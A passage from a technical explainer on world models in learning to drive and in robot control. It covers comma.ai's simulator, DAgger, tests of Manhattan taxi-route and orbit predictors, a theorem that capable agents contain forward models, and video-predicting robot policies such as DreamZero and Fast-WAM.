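Comma.ai makes openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trains its steering policy in a simulator built from recorded drives. One version of the simulator is a forward model. It takes two seconds of camera pictures and car positions, plus the car's next position in place of an action, and generates the next picture.

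A policy that trains in a simulator also needs target actions to learn from. The same network therefore predicts the path a human driver would take from the current situation, which makes it an outcome predictor too. When its only input was the past, however, it did not return to the lane after a deviation. According to comma.ai's companion blog post (2025), it had the same weakness as an ordinary behavioural clone because it had learned only from human drivers' paths.

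The team solved this by adding a future anchor, one second of pictures and positions from a few seconds later in the same recorded drive. The network then predicts a path from the simulated car's current position to where the human driver went. Like an inverse model, it uses both an earlier and a later state. The blog post compares what happens with and without the anchor when the simulated car is pushed half a metre to the left. With the anchor, the network's plans lead back to the recorded path.

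The policy that steers the real car is never given the anchor or any other information about the future. During training, it drives in the simulator using only recent pictures, and it learns to choose the action that the anchored network supplies as correct for each state it reaches.

For comparison, the team trained one policy by cloning and another in a simpler simulator, which shifts the recorded pictures to show the road from a slightly different position. All three then drove in MetaDrive, a separate driving simulator.

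| | Cloning | Shifted pictures | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicting recorded paths | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| Settled into a good position in the lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The cloned policy predicted the recorded paths most accurately but drove worst. Some tests started the policies slightly out of position, and the clone had never learned to correct this. The two simulators did about equally well, so the learned forward model was not essential for recovery. Both let the policy practise in states its own actions had led to, with training targets that led back to the recorded path. The shifted pictures are realistic only within about four metres of the recorded position, and other cars in them don't react to the learner. Goff and colleagues expect the world model to improve with more data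 and computing power.

Neither simulator required new driving during training. The world model learned from 400,000 one-minute recordings, about 6,700 hours. About 500 openpilot users then drove with the new policies for about two months. The policy from the world model steered for 52% of the distance on 40,026 trips, and the one from shifted pictures for 48% on 47,047 trips. A conventional system controlled the speed. These figures show that drivers were willing to use the policies, but they don't measure how often the policies had to recover from an error. The team reports no road trial of the clone.

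Using the anchor assumes that the car should rejoin the recorded drive, which works when the car has drifted by half a metre. But if the simulated car missed an exit that the human driver took, the anchor could still be on the exit road, and the "correct" path would lead towards a place the car could no longer safely reach.

### Asking the expert

DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, gets the missing information directly from the expert, so it doesn't need a forward model. The learner acts in the environment, and the expert says what they would have done in each state the learner reaches. The learner adds these answers to its training data, updates its policy and acts again. When the block lands in the bottom row, one answer is enough to distinguish Anna from Ben in that cell.

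How much this helps depends on what a mistake costs. Foster and colleagues define a recoverability parameter, $\mu$, as the most reward that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's loss is then at most about

$$\mu H\, \frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}.$$

If a wrong push wastes two steps, one there and one back, $\mu$ is 2. For runs of 100 steps, the factor $\mu H$ is then 200, while the corresponding factor in the older guarantee for cloning is $H^2 = 10{,}000$. If a wrong push sends the block off the table, $\mu$ can be as large as $H$, in which case the two factors are equal.

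In the worst case, asking the expert doesn't improve on cloning. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that the loss can still be about $|S|H^2/N$, because the expert's answers cover only the states the learner reached in training, and the learner may meet others later. Foster and colleagues found that when one rule covers every step, DAgger's guarantee is no better than their new one for cloning unless $\mu$ is well below 1. Both results concern guarantees that hold across a whole class of environments. Foster and colleagues cite many practical successes for methods like DAgger and say that existing theory is too coarse to explain them.

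The main drawback is the demand on the expert's time. Jain and colleagues point out that this limits how quickly a robot can learn. The learner also has to enter the difficult states before the expert can tell it what to do there, which is dangerous in a real car.

SAILOR and comma.ai's simulator both replace the human expert with a machine. SAILOR regularly applies its search to states from recent runs and trains the cloned policy on the corrected actions, which Jain and colleagues describe as a DAgger update with SAILOR as the expert. The anchored network has a similar role in comma.ai's simulator. Both can produce far more corrections than a person could, but these corrections always favour a return to the recorded behaviour. A human driver could instead recommend driving on when the car has just missed its exit.

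## A taxi-route predictor tested on detours

Before a predictor is used in unseen states, engineers can usually measure only how well it predicts new recordings of familiar behaviour. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a predictor can score almost perfectly on this measure and still have serious errors. They trained three networks on taxi trips through Manhattan, and the networks almost always predicted a legal next turn. But the street map implied by their directions was wrong, and two of the three could not handle detours.

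### Three sets of trips

The team started with public records of where taxis picked up and dropped off passengers. These records don't include the routes, so the team computed them on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each trip became a line of text with an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker. The networks, which followed the design of the 2019 language model GPT-2, learned to predict the next item in the line.

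The directions are the driver's actions, so such a network is a behavioural clone of whoever chose the route. The street map is a forward model, because it gives the intersection each turn leads to. The question was whether a good clone also contains the map.

One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. On new pairs of origin and destination, all three produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

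The networks also did well on two existing tests. Their preferred next turn was almost always legal, and a simple linear readout of their internal activity usually gave the taxi's current intersection. Vafa and colleagues added two stricter tests that look several turns ahead. If two routes bring a taxi to the same intersection with the same destination, they must allow the same continuations. In the first test, a network failed if, after one route, it generated a continuation containing a turn that it gave less than 1% probability after the other route. The second test used directions that are possible in one situation but not in another, and counted how often the network distinguished the two situations.

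For the detours, the team replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones that still left a route to the destination, then let the network continue.

| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training trips | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Correct intersection from the readout | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Same situation treated alike | 10% | 5% | 50% |
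| Different situations distinguished | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid trips without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid trips, 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The low scores for distinguishing situations partly result from good imitation. A perfect copy of a driver who takes only shortest routes gives almost no probability to legal turns that waste time, so its predictions can't be used to tell whether it distinguishes them from illegal turns. The detour test is fairer in this respect because any legal route to the destination counts as a success.

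A single detour seems to have been enough to make the first network fail. Its training trips averaged about 38 turns, and if 1% of turns are replaced, about 68% of trips of that length contain no replacement. The network completed a similar share of its trips, 69%, or 66% when each replacement was the legal turn it had rated lowest.

### Drawing the implied map

To see what map the networks' directions implied, the team generated routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections. They placed the intersections at their true positions and traced the routes one at a time. They drew the real street if a direction matched one, and otherwise drew a new street from the same intersection to the endpoint that made the most of the following directions work. They allowed only one street in each direction from an intersection, and limited the number of streets and their length.

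This procedure is biased towards the true map because it adds a false street only when no real one fits. Even so, the map from the network trained on random trips contained streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others.

Occasional slips in an otherwise correct map would not explain this. The team introduced random errors into correct routes until as many routes were invalid as in the network's output. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

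The networks' accuracy also depended on the choice of trips. The share of valid routes fell from over 95% to between 65% and 80% on trips between these random pairs, which changed the mix of origins and destinations but not the streets.

### Two maps that fit the same trips

This can happen on a small street grid. Intersections A, B and C lie in a row from west to east, with D, E and F directly south of them. Every recorded trip starts at A or D and ends at C or F, and the drivers always go east as far as they can before turning. For example, the trip from A to F is "east, east, south".

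No recorded trip uses the street that leaves B to the south. It runs straight to E on one possible map and bends west to D on another. Both maps fit every recorded trip, so a predictor could predict them all perfectly whichever map its behaviour matched.

Now a detour sends a taxi bound for F south from B. From there, the trip takes one "east" on the first map and two on the second. Like the two experts with identical recordings, the two maps differ only where nobody went. If the first map is correct but the network behaves as though the second were, the taxi will reach F and the network will then predict another "east", where there is no street.

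Tests that check only the next turn are weak because many situations allow the same turns. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

In a follow-up study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues found evidence that networks do merge such situations. They took networks that could already predict legal moves in the board game Othello and trained them further to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true boards, so the networks had recovered enough of the board to predict legal moves.

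### Why random trips helped

A driver who chooses turns at random will eventually go south from B, and the directions that follow show where that street leads. If B has three exits and the driver takes each with equal probability, the chance that ten visits include no turn south is $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 1.7%. If drivers always go east at B, their trips never show where the street south leads, however many the team records.

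The random-trip network also trained on 39 times as much text as the shortest-route network, but data alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The network trained on traffic-adjusted routes had 14 times as much text as the shortest-route network but handled detours no better, even though it was as large as the random-trip network.

The detours were also less of a test for the random-trip network, because its training trips already contained random legal turns and a detour rarely took it outside familiar behaviour. Its success therefore shows that wider training coverage helps, but not that the network can go beyond its training data. Even this network responded the same way to the same situation only half of the time.

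Othello gave similar results. With 10% of moves replaced by other legal moves, a network trained on championship games completed 5% of games without an illegal move, and one trained on computer-generated games completed 97%.

But random trips don't show what a skilled driver would do. This suggests training a predict-then-act policy's forward model on exploratory trips and its outcome predictor on expert trips, much as Tow and colleagues did with their robot.

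### Orbits without gravity

In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues asked the same question about physics. They simulated planets orbiting a sun under Newton's law of gravity and trained a network on 10 million such systems to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

The team then trained the network further to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, the network predicted the others poorly.

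In a larger version of the test, a program searched for the formula that best described the network's force predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one formula, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The program found Newton's law every time when it was run on a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

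The network could predict positions without using the law of gravity because only the sun's gravity acted on each planet in the simulation, so each planet followed an ellipse. A predictor can continue an ellipse from its shape, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton explained the forces behind it.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to how the 2025 network received its data. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by an unrelated code, so it had to learn which intervals were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, which made distances hard to compute.

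Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead. At first, small errors accumulated until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the past positions during training largely prevented this, because the network learned to continue from slightly wrong positions.

The network's representation depended on how many past positions it received. With 100 positions, a linear readout recovered the shape of the ellipse with $R^2 \approx 0.998$ (1 is perfect) and the force with $R^2 \approx 0.9$. With only two, the readout recovered the force almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.999$) but the ellipse less well.

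This limits the 2025 result, because a general-purpose network can represent the force if given suitable inputs. But it strengthens the case against judging a predictor by accuracy alone, since the network that was given a longer history and fitted ellipses predicted future positions better than the force-based network. The new study also used an easier setting, with the same gravitational strength in every system. It suggests, as speculation, that the force-based network would generalise better to very different situations.

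### Speeds outside the training range

Video predictors allow a more direct test, because their errors appear in the predicted motion. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video networks from scratch on simulated balls that rolled at constant speed, collided or fell. Given the first three frames, the network had to generate the rest.

For a ball rolling at constant speed, a network with 310 million parameters had an average speed error of 0.012 within the training range, close to the 0.010 error from measurement alone. For speeds and sizes outside that range, its error was 0.427. An even larger network did no better there, and more data did not reliably help. A medium-sized network's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

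The networks seemed to imitate the closest training example. One was trained only on fast balls, some moving left and some right. When given a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball reverse direction. Another was trained on red balls and blue squares, and it turned a blue ball into a square.

Unseen cases were easier to predict when training examples surrounded them. In the collision task, the team removed some combinations of speeds from the middle of the training range, and the network still predicted them well, but it made large errors on combinations outside that range. The bottom row of the small board is also outside the training range, because all the demonstrations are in the rows above it.

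New combinations of familiar objects fell between these cases. Each scene contained four of eight object types, which gives 70 combinations, and the team kept ten of these out of training for testing. People judged 67% of the network's test videos physically implausible when it had trained on six other combinations, compared with 10% when it had trained on 60. The number of training videos also grew tenfold, but Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to greater variety.

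Results from 2026 are more favourable. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six existing video networks to predict how a hanging ceiling lamp swings during an earthquake. The networks received the ceiling's movement as an input, but their training did not reward them for obeying an equation.

A real pendulum takes longer to complete a larger swing. Its period is 7.1% longer at 60 degrees than at 10 degrees. This effect was barely present in the training videos, where most swings were small. Yet after seeing two seconds of motion, five of the six networks reproduced it when the team released the lamp from angles up to 60 degrees.

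The networks also predicted the effects of changes in the shaking that no training video contained. The team created 63 new cases by halving, switching or stopping the ceiling's movement halfway through a video. The best network, Wan, predicted the effect accurately in 60 of them. Its errors also stayed moderate with new earthquakes, buildings, rod lengths and hanging objects.

But ordinary accuracy was still a poor guide to failures. A network called Hunyuan had the second-smallest position error on the unseen earthquake cases, yet when the team gave it a single picture of the lamp at 60 degrees, it predicted that the lamp would stay there, as if weightless. Given two seconds of video, it predicted the swing correctly. Hunyuan had learned the law of motion but couldn't infer from one picture how the motion should begin.

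The two sets of results don't contradict each other. Kang and colleagues' networks began with no exposure to motion, while the later ones had already learned from large video collections. That earlier training may have helped, but it wasn't sufficient, since none of the later networks produced a normal swing before it was shown the lamps. The lamp study also covers only a few mechanical systems, and its networks often missed brief impacts when a block rocked on the floor. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes video networks as capturing regularities that correlate with physical behaviour without strictly enforcing physical laws.

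### When an agent must contain a forward model

The taxi and orbit studies show that good predictions don't guarantee a good model of the environment. A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that does. If an agent is given goals and does well on enough that take several steps, its choices reveal an accurate forward model.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

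- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The effects of actions may involve chance, but their probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random.
- For every goal with up to $n$ successive parts, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

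In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. An example uses the slippery row, where "right" works with probability 0.8, with the added rule that the block returns to the middle whenever it reaches an end. One bet is that "right" will work at most $k$ times in ten attempts from the middle cell, and the other is that it will work more than $k$ times. Each bet requires a different first move, so the first move shows which bet the agent chose.

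For $k = 7$, "more than seven" has a probability of 68%, so a perfect agent chooses it. For $k = 8$, "at most eight" has a probability of 62%, so the agent switches. If "right" worked only half the time, the agent would switch between $k = 4$ and $k = 5$. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can therefore estimate how often the action works. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the forward model.

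If $P$ is the true probability of an outcome and $\hat P$ is the estimate, then for $n > 1$ the error is at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is about 0.19 for goals with 11 parts and 0.06 for goals with 101. Longer goals require a more accurate model because small differences in probability then affect which plan is better.

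Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. To move the block right in one step, the agent has to identify "right" as the better action, but it doesn't have to estimate whether that action works 80% or 60% of the time.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent sees only in part. The "stochasticity" in the title refers to agents that choose at random, since the original theorem already allowed for chance in the environment.

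For randomising agents, the extension requires $\delta$ to be below one half. An agent that chose each bet by a coin toss would always have at least half of the best possible chance of success, but we could learn nothing from its choices. The error limit is also looser, at about 0.10 instead of 0.06 in the example with 101 parts. In return, a variant of the proof needs far fewer goals, although the number of goals still grows exponentially with their length.

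### Why imitation is not enough

The theorem doesn't apply to a learner just because it imitates a skilled expert. If an expert pushes right on every board, you can't even tell from a perfect copy of the policy whether pushing right works, because the expert would also push right on a board where that fails.

The taxi networks come closer to the theorem's agents, since they accept many destinations as goals. But each destination is a single goal, and the networks reached it reliably only on familiar trips. To meet the theorem's condition, they would also have to follow instructions such as "go south from B, then be at E". If moves on the map involve no chance, every $P$ is 0 or 1, so the error limit is zero. An agent that met the condition for all two-part goals, even if it often failed, would have to contain the exact street map.

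A forward model doesn't determine the expert's policy. Richens and colleagues point out that planning requires both a model and a goal. The three taxi training sets came from the same map of Manhattan but contained different ways of driving. A learner with a perfect map would still need to know whether to take the shortest route, allow for traffic or wander at random.

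## Robots that predict video before they act

To act in unfamiliar places, a robot that predicts before it acts needs an outcome predictor that works there, but recordings of robots cover few places. Several teams have therefore built robot policies on video generators, networks that have learned from large video collections how scenes usually continue. In 2023, Du and colleagues presented UniPi, which generated a video of the task from a written instruction and the current image, then used an inverse model to infer the actions from it. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists UniPi among the forerunners of its world-action model, a single network that generates the video and the actions together.

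The main alternative is the direct action model, which outputs actions without predicting images. Advocates of video prediction argue that such a model learns about physics only from robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* attributes this argument to the team that built the UniWAM system.

### From a picture to a motor command

Ye and colleagues built their system, DreamZero, at the chip company NVIDIA. It has 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It began as Wan2.1, a network that continues a picture as a video, and then learned from about 500 hours of recordings in which people steered a two-armed AgiBot robot through everyday tasks in 22 places. It chooses its actions as follows:

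1. The network receives the instruction, the positions of the robot's joints and up to 6.6 seconds of recent camera pictures.
2. It starts with random noise in place of the next 1.6 seconds of video and the 48 motor commands for the same period.
3. In several passes, it removes the noise from the pictures and the commands together, which leaves a short video and a matching series of commands.
4. The robot carries out the commands while the network works on the next plan from the latest pictures. In the fastest version, a new plan is ready about seven times a second.
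5. Real pictures replace the predicted ones in the network's memory, so that errors in one prediction don't build up in the next.

Ye and colleagues describe the joint prediction as an outcome predictor combined with an inverse model, although one network learns both. DreamZero is therefore an imitator, not a planner. But its video part also learned from web video, a case the theorem on equal targets doesn't cover.

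In *mimic-video*, Pai, Achenbach and colleagues (2025) kept video prediction and action decoding separate. They adapted a video network with 2 billion parameters to robot scenes and then froze it. A smaller network, the action decoder, converts the video network's internal activity into commands. Only training the decoder requires recordings with actions.

### New places, new tasks and new bodies

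Ye and colleagues tested the AgiBot robot in places and with objects absent from its recordings. Ten tasks were familiar, such as folding a shirt, and ten were new, such as untying a shoelace or taking a hat off a mannequin. The team counted a task as new if the recordings lacked that motion with that type of object, so folding socks would be new to a robot that had folded only shirts. They also trained a version for a one-armed Franka robot on a public dataset. The table lists average task progress, a score that gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

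| Test | Runs per model | DreamZero | Best direct model with earlier robot training | Direct models without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, familiar tasks | 80 | 62.2% | 27.4% | near 0% |
| AgiBot, new tasks | 80 | 39.5% | 16.3% | below 1% |
| Franka, new tasks | 40 | 49% | 33% | not tested |

Complete successes were much rarer. On the Franka robot's new tasks, DreamZero succeeded in 9 of 40 runs (22.5%), compared with 5 of 40 (12.5%) for GR00T N1.6 and 3 of 40 (7.5%) for π0.5, both direct models. These counts are too small to settle the ranking.

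The direct models without earlier robot training are the fairest comparison with DreamZero, because they learned from the same robot recordings with a similar amount of computing. In a shorter test on easy pick-and-place tasks, direct models with 5 and 14 billion parameters both scored 0%, while DreamZero scored 21% and 50% at those sizes, so size does not explain the difference either. But DreamZero had been pretrained on video, and the direct models on images and text. Yu warns that extra pretraining data, practice at predicting future frames or easier optimisation can each raise a world-action model's scores without giving it a different target. The experiment can't separate these effects from any benefit of predicting video while acting.

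A direct model that scores 0% on easy tasks may also need a different kind of training data. Ye and colleagues deliberately collected varied recordings with little repetition, and they believe direct models learn poorly from such data. DreamZero scored 50% when trained on 500 hours of varied recordings and 33% when trained on 500 hours of repeated demonstrations.

To test transfer between bodies, the team filmed a different two-armed robot performing nine of the new tasks for 20 minutes and people performing them for 12 minutes, without recording the actions. After further training that included these videos, DreamZero's progress on the nine tasks rose from 38.3% to 55.4% with the robot videos and to 54.3% with the human ones. The standard errors are between 7.6 and 10.4 points, so either gain could be due to chance. The tasks were also new only to the part of the model that infers actions,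 because the outcome predictor had already trained on videos of these tasks.

DreamZero also learned to control the other robot from 30 minutes of recordings that included actions. It could then follow instructions about objects that were not in those recordings, such as teddy bears and paper bags. Ye and colleagues give examples of this but no success rate.

Pai and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of video pretraining. They built a direct model with the same type of action decoder as mimic-video and trained both on the same robot datasets. The direct model's main network was slightly larger, at 3 billion parameters, and had learned from images and text. On LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, mimic-video succeeded in 93.9% of runs and the direct model in 85.9%. Mimic-video matched the direct model's best result even when its decoder was trained on only a tenth of the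 recordings with actions.

In a second simulation, SIMPLER, mimic-video succeeded in 46.9% of runs and the direct model in 35.4%. These percentages are consistent with 24 runs on each of four tasks, which would mean 45 successes against 34. Eight of the 11 extra successes came from one task, which involved an aubergine, and the direct model was better at stacking blocks.

The team's results on a real robot are harder to interpret. With two human-like hands, mimic-video succeeded in 72% and 93% of runs on two tasks, compared with 42.6% and 74.1% for the best competing policy. That policy had about 155 million parameters, was trained on one task at a time and had no video pretraining, but it had the advantage of extra wrist cameras.

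### Removing the video at run time

Video prediction could help by guiding the robot's choice of action, or only by improving the network's internal representation of a scene during training.

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared these explanations in *Fast-WAM*, using four versions of one design with 6 billion parameters. Two generated video while acting, one by removing the noise from video and actions together and the other by finishing the video first. The third, called Fast-WAM, learned to predict video during training but at run time processed only the current picture before choosing its actions. The fourth did not predict video at run time or in its robot training. All four started from the same pretrained video network, so the fourth shows the effect of dropping further training in video prediction, not of dropping video altogether.

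On the tasks they had trained for, the first three versions performed about equally well, and the fourth was worse. When a real robot folded towels, the fourth version's success rate fell to 10%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may help mainly by improving representations. Despite the similar averages, results differed between tasks. In uncluttered simulated scenes, Fast-WAM pressed a stapler successfully in 90% of runs, compared with 52% and 50% for the versions that generated video, but those versions were better at moving the stapler onto a pad.

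Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, used the same design to test models outside their training conditions. They changed the camera position, lighting, background and other features of the scene. In a separate test, they cut the demonstrations per task from 40–50 to 10. They also withheld one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks at a time and trained on the other three. In one variant, they still trained the video part of the network on videos of the withheld tasks, without the actions.

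| Test | Predicts video in training and while acting | Predicts video in training only | No video prediction in robot training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, two-armed tasks (Yuan and colleagues) | 90.6% and 91.3% | 91.8% | 83.8% |
| LIBERO (Yuan and colleagues) | 98.5% and 98.0% | 97.6% | 93.5% |
| LIBERO, altered scenes (Zhou and colleagues) | 67.7% | 53.8% | not tested |
| LIBERO, 10 demonstrations per task (Zhou and colleagues) | 97.0% | 88.5% | not tested |
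| LIBERO, withheld tasks without video (Zhou and colleagues) | 6.3% | 2.1% | not tested |
| LIBERO, withheld tasks with video (Zhou and colleagues) | 69.9% | 5.9% | not tested |

In both studies, a good representation seems to be enough for familiar tasks. In new conditions, the robot also benefits from predicting while it acts. This benefit was largest when the videos showed tasks that the action part had never learned. The likely reason is that the video part had learned how these tasks should continue, and only the version that still predicted while acting could pass this knowledge to the action part.

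Without any recordings of the withheld tasks, both versions almost always failed. The pretrained video network therefore did not supply what the demonstrations lacked.

### How much of the future the robot needs

The robot may not need a finished video. Zhou and colleagues took a model that normally removes the noise from its video in ten passes and stopped the video part after the first. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the model with this single pass scored 89.8 percentage points higher than the version without run-time prediction in the withheld-task test with video. The other nine passes added less than one point.

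The input to the first pass contains only noise where the future pictures belong, but its output is already a prediction. In training, the network receives a mixture $(1-\tau)y + \tau\epsilon$ of the true future $y$ and random noise $\epsilon$, and learns to output $\epsilon - y$ with the smallest squared error. When $\tau = 1$, the input is pure noise and carries no information about $y$. The best possible output is then

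$$\epsilon - E[y \mid h],$$

where $h$ is everything else the network receives. Subtracting this output from the noise leaves $E[y \mid h]$, the average of all the futures that could follow, in the compressed code the network uses for pictures. The first pass of a well-trained network therefore amounts to a blurred forecast. The action part reads the internal activity that produces this forecast, which may contain more detail than the average. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the noise with zeros and retrained the model, its success rate on the withheld tasks fell from 97.2% to 9.8%. They suspect that the video network needs the kind of input it met in pretraining.

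These robots can average the possible futures without taking an average action, because their action part samples a complete series of commands instead of copying the average picture. *iWAM* (2026) instead links each noise sample to one particular future. During training, its video network converts the demonstrated future into the noise that would generate it, then runs once from that noise. The action part learns from the network's internal activity during that run. At run time, the system samples new noise and again runs the video network once, without generating the pictures.

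Zhou and colleagues built a single-pass system, Simple-WAM, and trained it with more examples that contain only noise. It succeeded in 79.5% of runs in the altered LIBERO scenes, compared with 67.7% for the version that generates a full video. They also tested it on a real two-armed robot, with 30 runs per task. When they changed the lighting, layout or background, Simple-WAM scored 69.2% and the version without run-time prediction scored 25.2%. On a new task, storing objects in a given order, Simple-WAM scored 2.2% without any recordings and 87.8% after learning from video without actions. These scores are consistent with an average over three criteria (grasping, placement and order), so they may include partly successful runs.

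*GlanceWAM* (2026) also supports prediction while acting. It reports that, within a single design, giving the robot a predicted picture improved performance on simulated kitchen tasks by 7.8%.

### The case for direct action models

The best evidence for video-based robots comes from tasks where they have video but no actions. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, the direct model π0.5 succeeded in 9.4% of runs on the withheld tasks, while Simple-WAM, which trained on the extra videos, succeeded in 73.6%. π0.5 did not use these videos because it cannot train on them directly. An inverse model could have labelled them with actions first, as in the Minecraft work, but the study did not test this. It therefore shows that video helps, but not that a robot must predict while it acts to benefit from it.

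Generating video doesn't guarantee this benefit either. LingBot-VA, another world-action model in the study, reached 71.1% on the withheld LIBERO tasks with video. In a similar test on RoboTwin, it reached only 1.1%, while the video-generating version of Yuan and colleagues' design reached 47.3%.

After extensive robot training, direct models have outperformed video-based ones in some tests. In the altered LIBERO scenes, π0.5 succeeded in 84.4% of runs, more than any world-action model in the comparison. Its lead over Simple-WAM was largest when the camera moved (78.4% against 55.6%) and when the background changed (94.1% against 72.9%). On Yuan and colleagues' towel-folding task, π0.5 had the highest success rate and the shortest completion time. These results are more credible because they come from teams presenting their own video-based systems.

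Pretraining also complicates this comparison. Before either test, π0.5 had learned from large collections of robot recordings, while Simple-WAM and Fast-WAM had not. Without this pretraining, π0.5 did much worse at folding towels than any version of Yuan and colleagues' system that had learned to predict video. The evidence suggests that video pretraining can partly replace robot recordings when they are scarce. It doesn't show which design would perform better if both were trained on plenty of video and robot recordings, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for larger models or after robot pretraining.

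The two designs can also be combined. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) added prediction to direct action models and found clear gains over models that learn only actions, particularly in long tasks and in scenes with moving objects. Keeping the prediction part more separate worked better when the direct model already had robot pretraining. *Action Images* (2026) instead adds actions to video prediction by drawing them as pictures inside the generated video, so the video network can act as a policy without a separate action part.

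### Wrong videos, hidden forces and delay

Most of DreamZero's failures began with a wrong video. According to Ye and colleagues, the robot carried out whatever the video showed, even when the plan was poor. The 5-billion-parameter version was more likely to generate things that weren't there and then act on them. Pai and colleagues found the same weak point by giving their action decoder the true future video instead of a predicted one. The simulated robot then succeeded almost every time, even when the video network had not been adapted to robot scenes, so turning a correct video into commands was the easier part.

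The average success rate of mimic-video in SIMPLER was highest when the decoder read the first pass over pure noise rather than a more finished video. Pai and colleagues suggest that finished predictions contain flaws that were absent from the real videos used to train the decoder.

A video can also look right but be impossible for the robot to carry out. Gao and colleagues note that one arm may be unable to reach a position that another can. If a video shows a cup being lifted from the back of a deep shelf, but the robot's elbow would hit the shelf above, no series of commands will produce that video. The proof for the 2017 robot assumed that the robot could always produce the person's result, so it doesn't apply in such cases. Training on the robot's own recordings makes such videos less likely, but it can't rule them out in an unfamiliar place.

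Images also don't show forces. Gao and colleagues point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact with the gripper uncertain. Once a gripper has closed around a rigid cup, squeezing harder hardly changes the image, so an inverse model that uses only images can't distinguish a light grip from a firm one. It can learn the usual grip from the demonstrations, but that grip may be too weak for a new cup that looks the same and is full of water, and the predicted video of a successful lift won't show this. A small test push can provide some of the missing information. Ye and colleagues suggest that future systems could predict touch and force as well as images.

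DreamZero also has trouble with tasks that require sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key. Ye and colleagues think their varied recordings may contain too few such movements, and they cite promising results from another world-action model on tasks with millimetre tolerances.

Even a prediction that was correct when the model started computing it can lead to errors if it arrives late. A basic version of DreamZero on one processor took about 5.7 seconds to produce each 1.6-second plan, so the robot would have spent most of its time waiting. The team reduced this to 150 milliseconds on two of NVIDIA's GB200 processors, partly by using only one pass through the model per plan. Cutting four passes to one without retraining lowered progress on a table-clearing task from 83% to 52%, but extra training on noisy pictures brought the single-pass version up to 74%.

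Yuan and colleagues' system took 810 milliseconds per plan when it generated the video first, compared with 190 for Fast-WAM. An object on a conveyor belt moving at half a metre per second travels about 40 centimetres in 810 milliseconds and about 10 in 190. Simple-WAM takes 75 milliseconds on a single consumer graphics card, only 13 more than the version without run-time prediction. *GlanceWAM* still generates pictures, but less often and in parallel with control, so the robot doesn't have to wait for them.
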